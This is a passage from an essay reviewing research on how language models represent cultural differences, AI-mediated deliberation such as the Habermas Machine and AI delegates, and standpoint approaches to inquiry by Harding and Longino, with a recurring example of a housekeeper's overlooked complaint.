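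Wedgwood and colleagues compared ways of prompting language models, using 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the gap between a model's answer and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For an English question with no country named, the gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each change to the prompt reduced the gap, and negative numbers mean the gap grew.

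| Model | Local language only | "I am from this country" | "Answer as if you are from this country" | "How would someone from this country answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language barely helped and sometimes hurt. One reason may be that a language is a poor guide to a culture, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues, since people in many different societies speak Arabic or Spanish. Jais, a locally built model designed for Arabic, predicted Arabic speakers' answers less accurately than any of the four general models.

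The models did best where people in a country differ from English speakers in obvious ways, especially on religion. They were weaker on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. So a model may have learned the best-known generalizations about a country and little else. Asking a model to predict opinion in a country also helps more than telling it where one comes from. A housekeeper who tells GPT-5.4 that she is from Jordan may still get something close to its default answer, though it could give a better account of Jordanian opinion if asked.

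*The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models internally represent 43 countries with how similar the countries' survey answers are. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, versus 0.25 for geographical distance. Models therefore hold some information about cultural differences, even if they don't use it in their default answers.

All such measurements are noisy. Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models, many of them small or old, and could place ten on a similar map. All ten, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. But changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on their map, a distance comparable to that between countries. In 49 of 117 model-question pairs, this kind of noise was larger than the differences between models. The general lean towards self-expression is therefore much better established than any one model's exact position.

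### A wrong average and a missing concept

A model's estimate of a group's average opinion can be wrong, or the model can lack or oversimplify a concept that the group uses. Surveys can detect the first failure, though national averages easily hide it. Suppose 1% of a country's people are domestic workers, who rate the wrong of being permanently on call at 9 out of 10, while everyone else rates it at 3. The national average is 3.06. A model that ignored the workers would estimate 3, and nobody would notice the error of 0.06.

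Surveys can't detect the second failure, because the people who write them choose the questions and possible answers in advance. A model could match every country's answers perfectly and still have no way to express what some respondents mean.

*PerCul* (2025) shows how this can happen. Researchers tested models on stories that depend on Persian customs. The models' accuracy fell by 6.6% to 14.5% when the stories were translated into English with GPT-4o, even though models are trained on far more English. One of the concepts affected was "respecting bread", which has no direct equivalent in Western cultures. Many Iranians treat bread as a blessing, and someone who finds a piece on the pavement may pick it up and put it where nobody will step on it.

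Suppose an Iranian woman tells the worldwide forum that her neighbour throws bread into the street. An English summary might record a complaint about litter or wasted food, which would describe the event correctly but leave out her point, that the act was disrespectful. A later survey on food waste could measure Iranian opinion accurately without anyone noticing the mistake. The models had done better with the stories in Persian, so at least part of the loss came from translation into English, the language a worldwide forum would most likely use. Newer models may well translate such stories better, but a reader who knows only the English version has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

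A language model can also have a concept but miss how it varies across cultures. Patients in some Asian countries describe depression through bodily complaints, such as tiredness or pain, more often than Western patients do. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) found that several widely used models ranked symptoms in much the same order for every culture, often overriding what the prompt said about a patient's background. Prompts in the local language helped somewhat. This resembles Falbo's point about distorting concepts, since everyone has the word "depression" but the standard picture of it fits some patients badly.

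The same thing may happen within one language. In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, a bachelor's thesis, Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o write as people with ADHD and compared the results with first-person Reddit posts. Zhang found that the model's stories tended to force experience into official diagnostic terms. This is suggestive, but Zhang began with categories of misnarration from the philosophical literature, which made such patterns easier to find.

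The second failure is difficult in principle to measure. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) proposes treating it as a deficit, calculated as the interpretive resources available in principle minus those a group can actually use. This could reveal that some people lack access to a concept that others already have. But to apply it to a concept nobody has recorded, an auditor would first have to know what was missing.

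### Three accounts of the damage

Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice to AI systems that generate text and images. They distinguish four forms, and their evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model repeats prejudices from its training text that discredit a group. The evidence cited is a 2023 test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 known falsehoods. GPT-3.5 wrote up 80 of them, including a denial of what Uyghurs report about detention camps in China. GPT-4 wrote up all 100 when NewsGuard repeated the test. These results show that the models would produce such claims on request, but not how often they did so without being asked.

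*Manipulative testimonial injustice* occurs when people deliberately use AI to discredit others. Users of the forum 4chan circulated instructions for making racist images with Microsoft's image generator, and investigators at Bellingcat reproduced the method. The case is well documented, but the prejudice came from the users.

*Hermeneutical ignorance*, in which a system lacks the concepts to represent some people's experience, is the closest of the four to a missing concept. Their main example is a blogger's discussion of AI-generated group selfies in which Native Americans, Japanese warriors, and Spanish conquistadors posing with Aztec warriors all wear the same broad American smile. The pictures illustrate the idea well, but a few images chosen by a blogger can't show how common the problem is. The Persian stories and the depression study are better evidence.

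*Access injustice* occurs when people receive worse information because of who they are or what language they speak. Kay and colleagues cite a systematic comparison in which GPT-3.5, asked about deaths in particular airstrikes, gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew, and higher figures in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, than in Turkish. That model is old, but Gemini's more frequent refusals in Arabic suggest that a person's language still affects what she can find out.

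Mollema adds a fifth form, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which reliance on AI gradually makes people lose concepts of their own. His example comes from the Akan people of Ghana, for whom *okra* is what gives life to the body and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT four questions, including what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, and none of the answers used Akan concepts. He accepts that a model can define these words when asked, but objects that it never uses them to explain anything unprompted.

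Four questions in English are weak evidence even of that, though one would expect his result from a system that favours typical answers. The claim that people will lose the concepts needs much more evidence. Suppose 10% of what a community reads uses a certain concept, and then a model that never uses it begins writing half of everything they read. The share falls to 5%. If people go on writing as before, it stays there. If each generation instead uses the concept only as often as it appears in what they read, the share halves each generation and is about 0.3% after five. The outcome depends on whether people change their own usage, and Mollema offers no data on that. Researchers could find out by tracking the vocabulary of heavy and light users of AI over several years.

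*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl 2024) argues that profiling can cause this injustice by isolating people from one another. Websites use profiles to show each user different posts, products and job advertisements, so a woman who sees only low-paid jobs can't tell whether everyone else sees the same ones. Milano and Prunkl call this "epistemic fragmentation" and contrast it with Farley's class at Cornell, where women could compare experiences. Isolation can keep a group from forming a concept or other people from adopting it. It can also keep someone from applying a concept she already has, as when a woman knows what discrimination is but not that an algorithm has discriminated against her.

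Milano and Prunkl rely mainly on two cases. In one, researchers found that setting a Google profile to "female" produced fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. In the other, a US health-care program gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because it used past spending as a measure of illness and Black patients had less access to care. In both cases researchers, not the people affected, discovered the pattern. That fits the argument, although two cases can't show how often people would have discovered such patterns without profiling. Milano and Prunkl also acknowledge that social media have made it easier than ever for members of marginalized groups to find one another.

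They don't discuss chatbots, but private conversations with a chatbot have the same feature. If a thousand housekeepers each ask a chatbot how to cope with an employer who calls at midnight, the company that runs it could in principle notice the pattern, while each housekeeper might think the problem is hers alone.

### Models as translators and aids to articulation

A language can express a concept without having a word for it. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines a lexical gap as a concept with no single-word equivalent in another language, even if a phrase can convey it. English speakers can understand "respecting bread" after a sentence or two of explanation. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) found that people consistently prefer translations of difficult sentences when the translations include such explanations, which standard machine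 translation tends to omit. A forum could require translations to include them.

*Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian 2026) argues that certain concepts, such as honorifics, can't be mapped from one language to another without loss. An honorific can matter morally. If a housekeeper uses a form reserved for superiors when she agrees to a midnight request, this may suggest that she didn't feel free to refuse. A translator can explain this in a note, but only if they realize that the honorific matters.

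Models may also help people put an experience into words. Kay and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could offer alternative interpretations, retrieve stories from history, or share similar experiences from other users who consent. They did not test the idea, and they add that it can't replace meeting other people. Such help is likely to work best when the concept already exists but the person hasn't connected it with her own life. Zhang notes that people in online ADHD communities repeatedly write that their lives finally make sense once they have the concept. A chatbot could help them make that connection years earlier.

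When the concept doesn't exist yet, a chatbot may be less useful, or even harmful. But the housekeeper can use it at one in the morning, when she can't attend a meeting. If it asks whether overtime pay would solve her problem, and she realizes that it wouldn't, she has taken a step that a wage survey would never have prompted. If it offers advice on work–life balance instead, it has misclassified her complaint before anyone else has heard it. Researchers could test which outcome is more common by having housekeepers describe their situation before and after talking to a chatbot, then asking other housekeepers which description they recognize.

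The skew in models also has to be compared with the skew in the people who would otherwise lead the inquiry. So far, as Ord observes, these have mostly been philosophers and other intellectuals, few of whom could say much about the values of people in Kyrgyzstan. Daryani, Nguyen, Wedgwood and their colleagues gave their questions only to models, so their results don't show whether professors or diplomats would come closer to the survey answers. The models might well be closer. They are also easier to audit, since a researcher can ask a model the same question in thirty wordings, which nobody could do with a panel of philosophers.

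But people from different countries don't all have the same blind spots. A Chinese delegate would probably have known how much people in China trust their institutions, and could have corrected GPT-5.4. If delegates everywhere prepared with the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

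## Does AI-mediated deliberation hear more people or fewer?

Delegates who prepare with the same language model may share its mistakes. A forum could also give a model a much larger role through AI-mediated deliberation, in which an AI system summarizes people's views, drafts common statements or speaks for participants. Far more people could contribute to one discussion than any human chair could listen to, but the system would also determine how each person's views are interpreted and how much of them is passed on.

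### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the theorist of the public sphere. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Each participant communicates privately with the system, not with the other participants, and each question takes about fifteen minutes.

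1. Each person has five minutes to write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions (32, for example).
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as a ranked-choice election in which everyone's ballot has equal weight.
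5. People see the leading drafts, rank them for themselves, and privately write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts, predicts and counts again with the critiques added. People rank the revised drafts, then choose between the revised winner and the original one.

The researchers made both models by training Chinchilla, an older language model, on earlier participants' ratings and rankings.

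### What the experiments found

In 75 groups, one extra member acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

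The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They also preferred it to new drafts the system wrote without the critiques, so they weren't just favouring the latest draft.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares for and against, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, while groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge. Groups seemed to converge about as much when a human mediator's statement won, so the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

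To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", using a model that turns text into numbers. They then estimated the weight *w* that best fitted

statement = *w* × (minority's average) + (1 − *w*) × (majority's average).

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions averaged 1 and the minority's −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28 after the critiques. Participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

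This is good evidence that the system doesn't simply write what most people think. But the measure counts people as a minority only if they are on the less popular side of a yes-or-no question. Suppose a group discusses whether households should pay for the hours a housekeeper spends on call. The housekeeper says yes, like everyone else, and adds that nobody should be able to buy all of her time. The measure would count her as part of the majority and would not show whether the statement included her further point.

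### One dissenter among five

A made-up example shows what the ranked count could do for her. The system drafts three statements:

- *Pay:* households should pay for every hour on call.
- *Pay and disagree:* households should pay for every hour on call, and the group disagrees about whether anyone may be on call permanently.
- *Ban:* nobody should be permanently on call at any wage.

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
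|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the group | Pay | Pay and disagree | Ban |
| Two others | Pay and disagree | Pay | Ban |
| The housekeeper | Ban | Pay and disagree | Pay |

If everyone voted only for a favourite, the first two statements would tie and the housekeeper's vote would make no difference. A ranked count that compares the statements in pairs also uses her second choice, which makes *Pay and disagree* the winner, by three to two over *Pay* and four to one over *Ban*. Adding twenty reworded copies of *Pay* wouldn't change this, because *Pay and disagree* would beat each of them three to two.

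*Pay and disagree* still loses if three of the other four prefer *Pay*. The result also depends on the steps before the count. If the second model misclassifies her opinion as a complaint about money and predicts that she would rank *Pay* first, *Pay* wins by three to two, and the group may never see the statement she would have supported. If no draft mentions permanent availability, the winning draft won't either, however the rankings are counted.

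The designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, acknowledge both risks in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They write that the original system did nothing to make its drafts diverse except avoid exact repeats, and they warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to explain their views or who write non-standard English.

Producing many drafts helps if a point is uncommon, but not if the drafting model has misunderstood it, because every draft will then leave it out. In that case the housekeeper's best protection is the critique, where she can write that the statement missed what she meant. But she has to notice the omission and explain it in a paragraph to a system that has just misunderstood her.

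### Summarizing hundreds of opinions

A statement long enough to include most of what five people think is too short to do the same for a thousand. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on longer summaries, using the DeliberationBank dataset. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten public questions, and five models wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score all 18 models from 0 to 1.

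To study people in the minority, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They first counted someone as in the minority if that person believed their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model scored lower at representing these people's opinions than other people's, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The 0.08 gap is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models' overall scores.

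They also looked for minorities statistically, by turning each opinion into a point in space and picking out points far from their neighbours. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For opinions picked at random, the difference was at most 0.002.

Fewer than 10% of the people identified by either method were identified by both. One person felt unusual for wanting more data before judging tariffs, although many others had written much the same. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha, which was statistically rare, but didn't consider this a minority view.

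Neither method selects for people in marginalized positions. The housekeeper may assume that anyone who knew her situation would agree with her, so she wouldn't describe her opinion as unusual. If she writes in everyday words, her comment may also closely resemble hundreds of complaints about long hours. A forum could protect both of the study's minorities and still overlook her.

The size of the gaps is uncertain because the judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48). A judge that has seen few unusual opinions may also misjudge how well a summary covers them. The gaps may be different for models released since the study.

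### Groups made up entirely of AI systems

Some proposals would also use AI systems as participants, for example to speak for people who can't attend. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined how groups of five AI agents handle 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In 1,320 of the 1,980 runs, the agents held a two-round discussion. In the other 660, they only answered the same survey twice, for comparison.

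The main yardstick was the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as values and arguments, and rank a shorter list of policies. For every pair of participants *i* and *j*, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate (*c*ᵢⱼ) and how closely their rankings do (*p*ᵢⱼ). With *m* pairs in the group,

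DRI = 1 − (2/*m*) × Σ |*c*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢⱼ|.

Suppose a group has two people whose ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8 but whose rankings of the policies correlate at only 0.2. They see the issue in similar terms but want different things, for reasons that the listed considerations don't explain. Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If their rankings correlated at 0.7, the score would be 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. A pair who disagree about the considerations can also score highly if they disagree about policy to the same extent.

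The agents discussed politely and gave reasons, and an automated measure of these behaviors scored them almost as high as people. But the index rose by only about 0.03 on average, even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents gained most on a practical local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and became less consistent on contested ethical questions such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

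Flechtner also measured diversity as the average distance between participants' survey answers. For people, it fell from 18.8 to 17.6. For the agents, it rose from about 6.5, roughly a third of the human figure, to 6.8 or 6.9. The agents' low starting point matters more than this slight increase. It is unsurprising, because most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, but mixing models from different companies raised the figure only to about 9.5.

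In a smaller pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints drawn from real participants' answers. These agents started further apart than people do, at 27.7, but their discussions didn't improve the index. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about policy, while people moved more on policy. The pilot was small, but it is a reason for caution about asking a model to play an absent housekeeper, or a person born in 2300, in a discussion among other models.

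These results concern groups of AI agents, so they don't show what happens when people use a system like the Habermas Machine. Like the surveys in deliberative polls, the index covers only what somebody listed beforehand, and Flechtner acknowledges that it doesn't measure power.

### Sending a delegate

An AI delegate has an advantage over a model playing a role because a real person briefs it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where every user has an AI agent. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins discussions without her, writes an opinion in her name and ranks the proposed group statements. She can later correct anything it has written.

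This could suit the housekeeper, since a single briefing could give her a say in hundreds of discussions. However, agents that relied only on their notes wrote opinions that were more alike than those of agents that had first interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity within a discussion was 0.745 with notes alone and 0.649 after an interview, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who completed one may differ from the rest, so the true difference could be smaller.

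Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but a user who doesn't read what her agent writes can't notice that it has misrepresented her. Even when a user corrects her agent's notes, the correction changes only what it writes in future.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues asked 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an AI delegate to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for the single system. On a fuller questionnaire, sending a delegate closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction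 between the single system and joining the discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

Those figures measure how people felt about the process, not whether anyone understood them. The study also did not include a discussion among several humans. When asked whether they would prefer such a discussion to sending an agent, participants split evenly.

Delegates don't interrupt one another, but they can still have unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent had more influence on the result if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of Mistral Large. People who know how to instruct an agent, or who can afford a better one, could therefore gain an advantage. Whether an agent argued from personal stories or from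 structured logic made no significant difference. Young and Sanders would welcome that result if it also held for delegates of real people.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents drafted policies in their own words and agreed as soon as the procedure allowed. The researchers switched to budgets so that some disagreement would last. Quick agreement leaves little time to consider an unfamiliar complaint, but the budget has four fixed headings, so the agents can't add one for a concern those headings leave out.

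### Is agreement the right aim?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine is designed for the wrong goal, even if it achieves that goal well. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't want discussion organized to produce consensus. Volpe thinks optimizing for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views with one another. According to Zaghouani, Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the system's training data, target and method of combining opinions all reflect a particular view of what democratic deliberation should achieve.

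A system designed to find common ground may miss new moral knowledge, because a new moral claim usually starts as a disagreement.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that common ground can consist of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, including an agreed description of what still divides them, so it does not require consensus. People may also accept a result as fair without agreeing with it. The statements are only proposals, which participants can revise or reject.

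*Pay and disagree* is a statement of this kind, so the system can in principle do what the designers describe. But it may not tend to, because it selects drafts by how highly it predicts people will rank them, and a draft that mentions a disagreement wins only if enough people prefer it to one that leaves it out. Flechtner adds that a draft can rank highly either because people have come to understand one another or because it is vague enough to suit them all. Measuring the Deliberative Reason Index before and after a mediated discussion would help to distinguish these cases.

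Low and colleagues looked for a trade-off of this kind by comparing ten ways of producing a group statement in each of ten discussions. The website's own method produced the statements that agents were most likely to recognize as theirs, but these were fairly general. A model told to be specific wrote statements that a policymaker could more easily use. Two AI judges disagreed about whether this specificity made the statements less representative. In comparisons with an ordinary summary, one judge found the specific statement more representative 26% of the time, and the other 87%. The trade-off is plausible, but its size is unknown.

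A forum could also publish several statements instead of one. In generative social choice, an approach developed by Sara Fish and colleagues, a language model helps write a slate of statements, with mathematical guarantees that the slate represents people's opinions proportionally. Roughly, if 1,000 people get ten statements, a group of 100 who share a view has a claim to one of them. Ten housekeepers would have a claim to a statement only if the slate had 100. The guarantees also depend on the model being able to predict which statements people would support. Flechtner doubts that it can, though most of the evidence in *The Deliberative Deficit* is about how AI agents deliberate, which is only indirectly relevant.

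Participants would be better able to object if they could trace what happened to their contributions. Zaghouani proposes removing one person's contribution, generating the statement again and seeing which clauses change. If nothing changes when the housekeeper's paragraph is removed, the system probably hadn't used it. The method has yet to be tested, and it would take a lot of computing in a large forum.

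### Gains and losses at each stage

The evidence is uneven across the six stages at which a forum can lose what someone knows.

| Stage | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Conjecture: a model could sort questions proposed by millions of people | Found: the Habermas Machine's designers chose the questions |
| Inviting people | Conjecture: cheap mediation makes room for everyone | Found: some people are less willing to join if AI is involved |
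| Speaking | Found: participants felt little pressure to conform | Found: delegates working from notes write similar opinions |
| Being believed | Conjecture: anonymity keeps prejudice about identity out | Conjecture: models misjudge people who write non-standard English |
| Being understood | Conjecture: simpler texts and translation help more people follow and reply | Conjecture: a model files an unfamiliar complaint under a familiar heading |
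| Being counted | Found: minorities in groups of five gained weight after critiques | Found: long summaries represent minority opinions less well |

In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions for discussion from examples, and the researchers vetted them to avoid provoking offensive comments. That precaution was reasonable in an experiment on volunteers, but in a worldwide forum, similar vetting could exclude complaints about sexual violence or racism, which are hard to discuss without someone taking offence.

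Anonymous writing removes some of the inequalities that researchers have found in human groups. Nobody can interrupt a paragraph, and nobody can discount it because of the writer's sex, accent or job if these don't show. But anonymity can hide relevant experience. "Being on call at night wears you down" is better evidence from someone who has done it for ten years than from someone who is guessing.

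For many people the first barrier is the forum's own language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an EU-funded project called iDem, which uses language models to simplify texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Its researchers judged that 92% to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one example, "life expectancy at birth" in Scotland in 2018–20 became how long babies born there in those years "were expected to live". The new wording is much easier to read but slightly wrong, because such figures usually summarize the death rates of the period and don't predict how long those babies will live. A reader who sees only the simple version can't tell that the meaning has changed.

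Sharoff also suggests that models could turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions prefer. This might get the housekeeper a hearing she would not otherwise get. But the model would have to select which argument to draw from her story, and a story about a midnight call could easily become an argument for overtime pay. Young wanted listeners to learn to follow stories, and they would also have less reason to do so.

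Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, keep the stories in the speakers' own voices. They recorded interviews with 90 people about the minimum wage and hiring. When a user drafted a policy, a model picked clips that explained each person's likely view of it. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the clips reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted levels of support. The sample was small and the model still chose the clips, but a listener could hear a point that the model had no category for.

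Some people would stay away. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were sceptical about AI. If reluctant people are more common in groups that have had bad experiences with automated decisions, AI mediation could reduce attendance among the people a forum most needs to hear. The survey result, as Sharoff reports it, doesn't show whether they are more common in those groups.

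### From five people to eight billion

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large forum could work in layers. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the statements at every level. Eight billion people would need only ten rounds.

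Nobody has shown that the results from groups of five would hold at such a scale, and small departures from proportional weight would compound over ten rounds. In the experiments, critiques raised a minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36, which multiplied its odds (its share divided by everyone else's) by about 1.38. If that happened in all ten rounds, a group with 1% of humanity would end with about 20% of the weight. If its odds instead fell by a tenth each round, it would end with about 0.35%. Neither assumption is realistic, but the range shows that a fair result in one group is little evidence that the whole process would be fair.

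The same model would probably also serve every table, so if it mistook the housekeepers' complaint for one about wages, it would make that mistake at all of them. Each housekeeper could object to the statement at her own table but, as with private chatbot conversations, she couldn't know that thousands of others were making the same objection.

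## Can an inquiry be designed to correct for its own standpoint?

Even without a shared AI system, a worldwide forum could misunderstand the housekeeper's complaint at every table if its organizers all made the same assumption. Sandra Harding's principle of strong objectivity is meant to address such assumptions. She wants inquirers to begin from marginalized lives and to examine themselves as critically as they examine their subject.

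### Why Harding thinks neutrality is too weak a test

Scientists usually try to be objective by keeping their values out of their results. One way is to have other people repeat an experiment. If a result depends on one team's politics, a team with different politics will probably get a different result. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, accepts that repetition exposes values on which researchers differ. But repetition can't expose a value they all share, because every team will make the same mistake. She thinks members of a profession that excludes women and Black people are unlikely to notice sexist or racist assumptions that benefit all of them.

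Hypothesis testing also starts too late, after somebody has already chosen the problem and the concepts that describe it. Even a flawless survey about hours and wages would therefore miss the housekeeper's complaint.

Harding thinks the ideal of neutrality also demands too much, because it tells researchers to remove all values, even those that help research. Feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences, for example, had political aims and found biases that supposedly neutral research had missed.

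An inquiry that begins from marginalized lives takes its questions from them. In Harding's example, drawn from Dorothy Smith's work, a sociologist who starts with women's daily lives notices that women do most of the work of caring for bodies and for the places where people live, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. She can then ask why women do this work and how the arrangement affects the economy and the state. Much of the answer will lie outside those women's lives, in what powerful people do. Harding writes that marginalized lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". Anyone can start from these lives, as Hegel did when he thought about slavery without being a slave. No single life is enough, so inquirers have to start from many, including some that conflict.

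Inquirers also have to study themselves, which Harding calls "strong reflexivity". Their shared beliefs affect every stage of the work, from choosing a problem to deciding when to stop. The organizers of a forum on domestic work might find out how many of them employ housekeepers and who pays for the forum. Harding thinks inquirers can study themselves properly only from the perspective of people their institution has marginalized. According to the abstract of her *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, this is because a standpoint outside a discipline provides the distance needed to assess it.

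Harding doesn't expect anyone to escape history this way. Results will still contain assumptions that later generations recognize as typical of the period that produced them, and she expects more useful theories to replace her own. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's hope for a final answer. She writes that only members of powerful groups could imagine that all rational creatures, "past, present, and future", should prefer their standards.

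### Asking poor people what poverty is

In *Realising poverty in all its dimensions*, Bray, de Laat and colleagues describe a study that put much of this into practice. ATD Fourth World, an international anti-poverty movement, worked with Oxford University researchers to run it in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, Britain and the United States. The participants were 665 people living in poverty, 262 practitioners who worked with them, and 164 academics.

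1. Each country had a research team that included four to six people with experience of poverty.
2. People in poverty, practitioners and academics met in separate groups to work out what poverty consists of. The groups of people in poverty usually met for 14 hours or more, while the others sometimes took only half a day.
3. The team merged the three lists into a national one and took it back to members of the groups for discussion.
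4. Thirty-two representatives from the six countries spent a week reducing 71 national "dimensions" of poverty to nine.

Three of the nine were familiar to researchers: lack of decent work, insufficient and insecure income, and material and social deprivation. The other six were suffering "in body, mind and heart", struggle and resistance, disempowerment, maltreatment by institutions, maltreatment by other people, and unrecognized contributions. By Bray and colleagues' count, the Multidimensional Poverty Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and living standards, captures only three of the nine. Many participants also rejected the words "coping" and "resilience", which they associated with the demands of welfare officials, and chose "resistance" instead.

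Some of this was known by 2001, when the World Bank wrote that institutions often treated poor people badly and shut them out of power. But when the Bank tried out a broader measure of poverty in 2018, it added security and left out disempowerment. So the study mostly moved known facts into the definition of poverty, where experts had not put them. The article also doesn't show what the academics would have left out by themselves, because it gives only the merged results.

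*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (ATD Fourth World, 2021), a discussion among the study's coordinators, acknowledges that nobody living in poverty belonged to the international team that led the study. Robert Walker, the team's senior academic, says that compromise had serious drawbacks and leaves open whether the result was good research. The team in Bangladesh considered environmental damage a dimension of poverty, but the other teams disagreed, and it became one of five "modifying factors". Tanzania's "harmful beliefs", such as beliefs about witchcraft, became "cultural beliefs" so that the category could also cover the American belief that anyone can succeed. This helped people in the other countries recognize themselves in the category, but it removed the moral judgment expressed by "harmful".

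Another coordinator, Xavier Godinot, says the World Bank wouldn't have listened without a university like Oxford. So a study meant to show that poor people have knowledge depended on academics for its credibility. It did get some response from officials. Insee (2026), a working paper from France's statistics office, records that the office consulted ATD Fourth World in late 2020 about new survey questions on administrative difficulties. According to ATD Fourth World, people in poverty helped devise the questions. Insee (2023) describes later joint work, in which groups identified features of isolation that were "missing" from the office's account.

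### Longino's rules for criticism

The philosopher of science Helen Longino agrees that people can't see assumptions that everyone around them shares. Her remedy is criticism from people who don't share them. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) lists the four conditions Longino set out in 1990. A community needs recognized venues for criticism. It needs uptake, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. It needs some shared standards that critics and defenders can use to judge an argument. And its members need equal intellectual authority, which Longino later called "tempered" because expertise can still count but social power should not.

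Suppose Longino and Harding each organized a session on domestic work. Longino would invite people with many different views, publish their objections, and expect the participants to answer them or change their position. If a housekeeper objected and the chair only thanked them, the session would fail her test of uptake. Harding would start before the topic was set, using the housekeeper's day to decide what the session should be about, and would then investigate the organizers.

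Harding's approach is more useful when nobody has made the criticism yet, because a venue doesn't help someone who doesn't know she has a complaint. Longino's is more useful once several groups have made conflicting claims, since Harding says less about how to judge between them. But Longino's shared standards can also be an obstacle. If the session accepts only measurable harms, the housekeeper has to challenge that standard, by appealing to other standards the session accepts, before she can make her case. A forum could use both approaches, taking its questions from marginalized lives and then testing the answers by Longino's rules.

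### Diversity or disadvantage?

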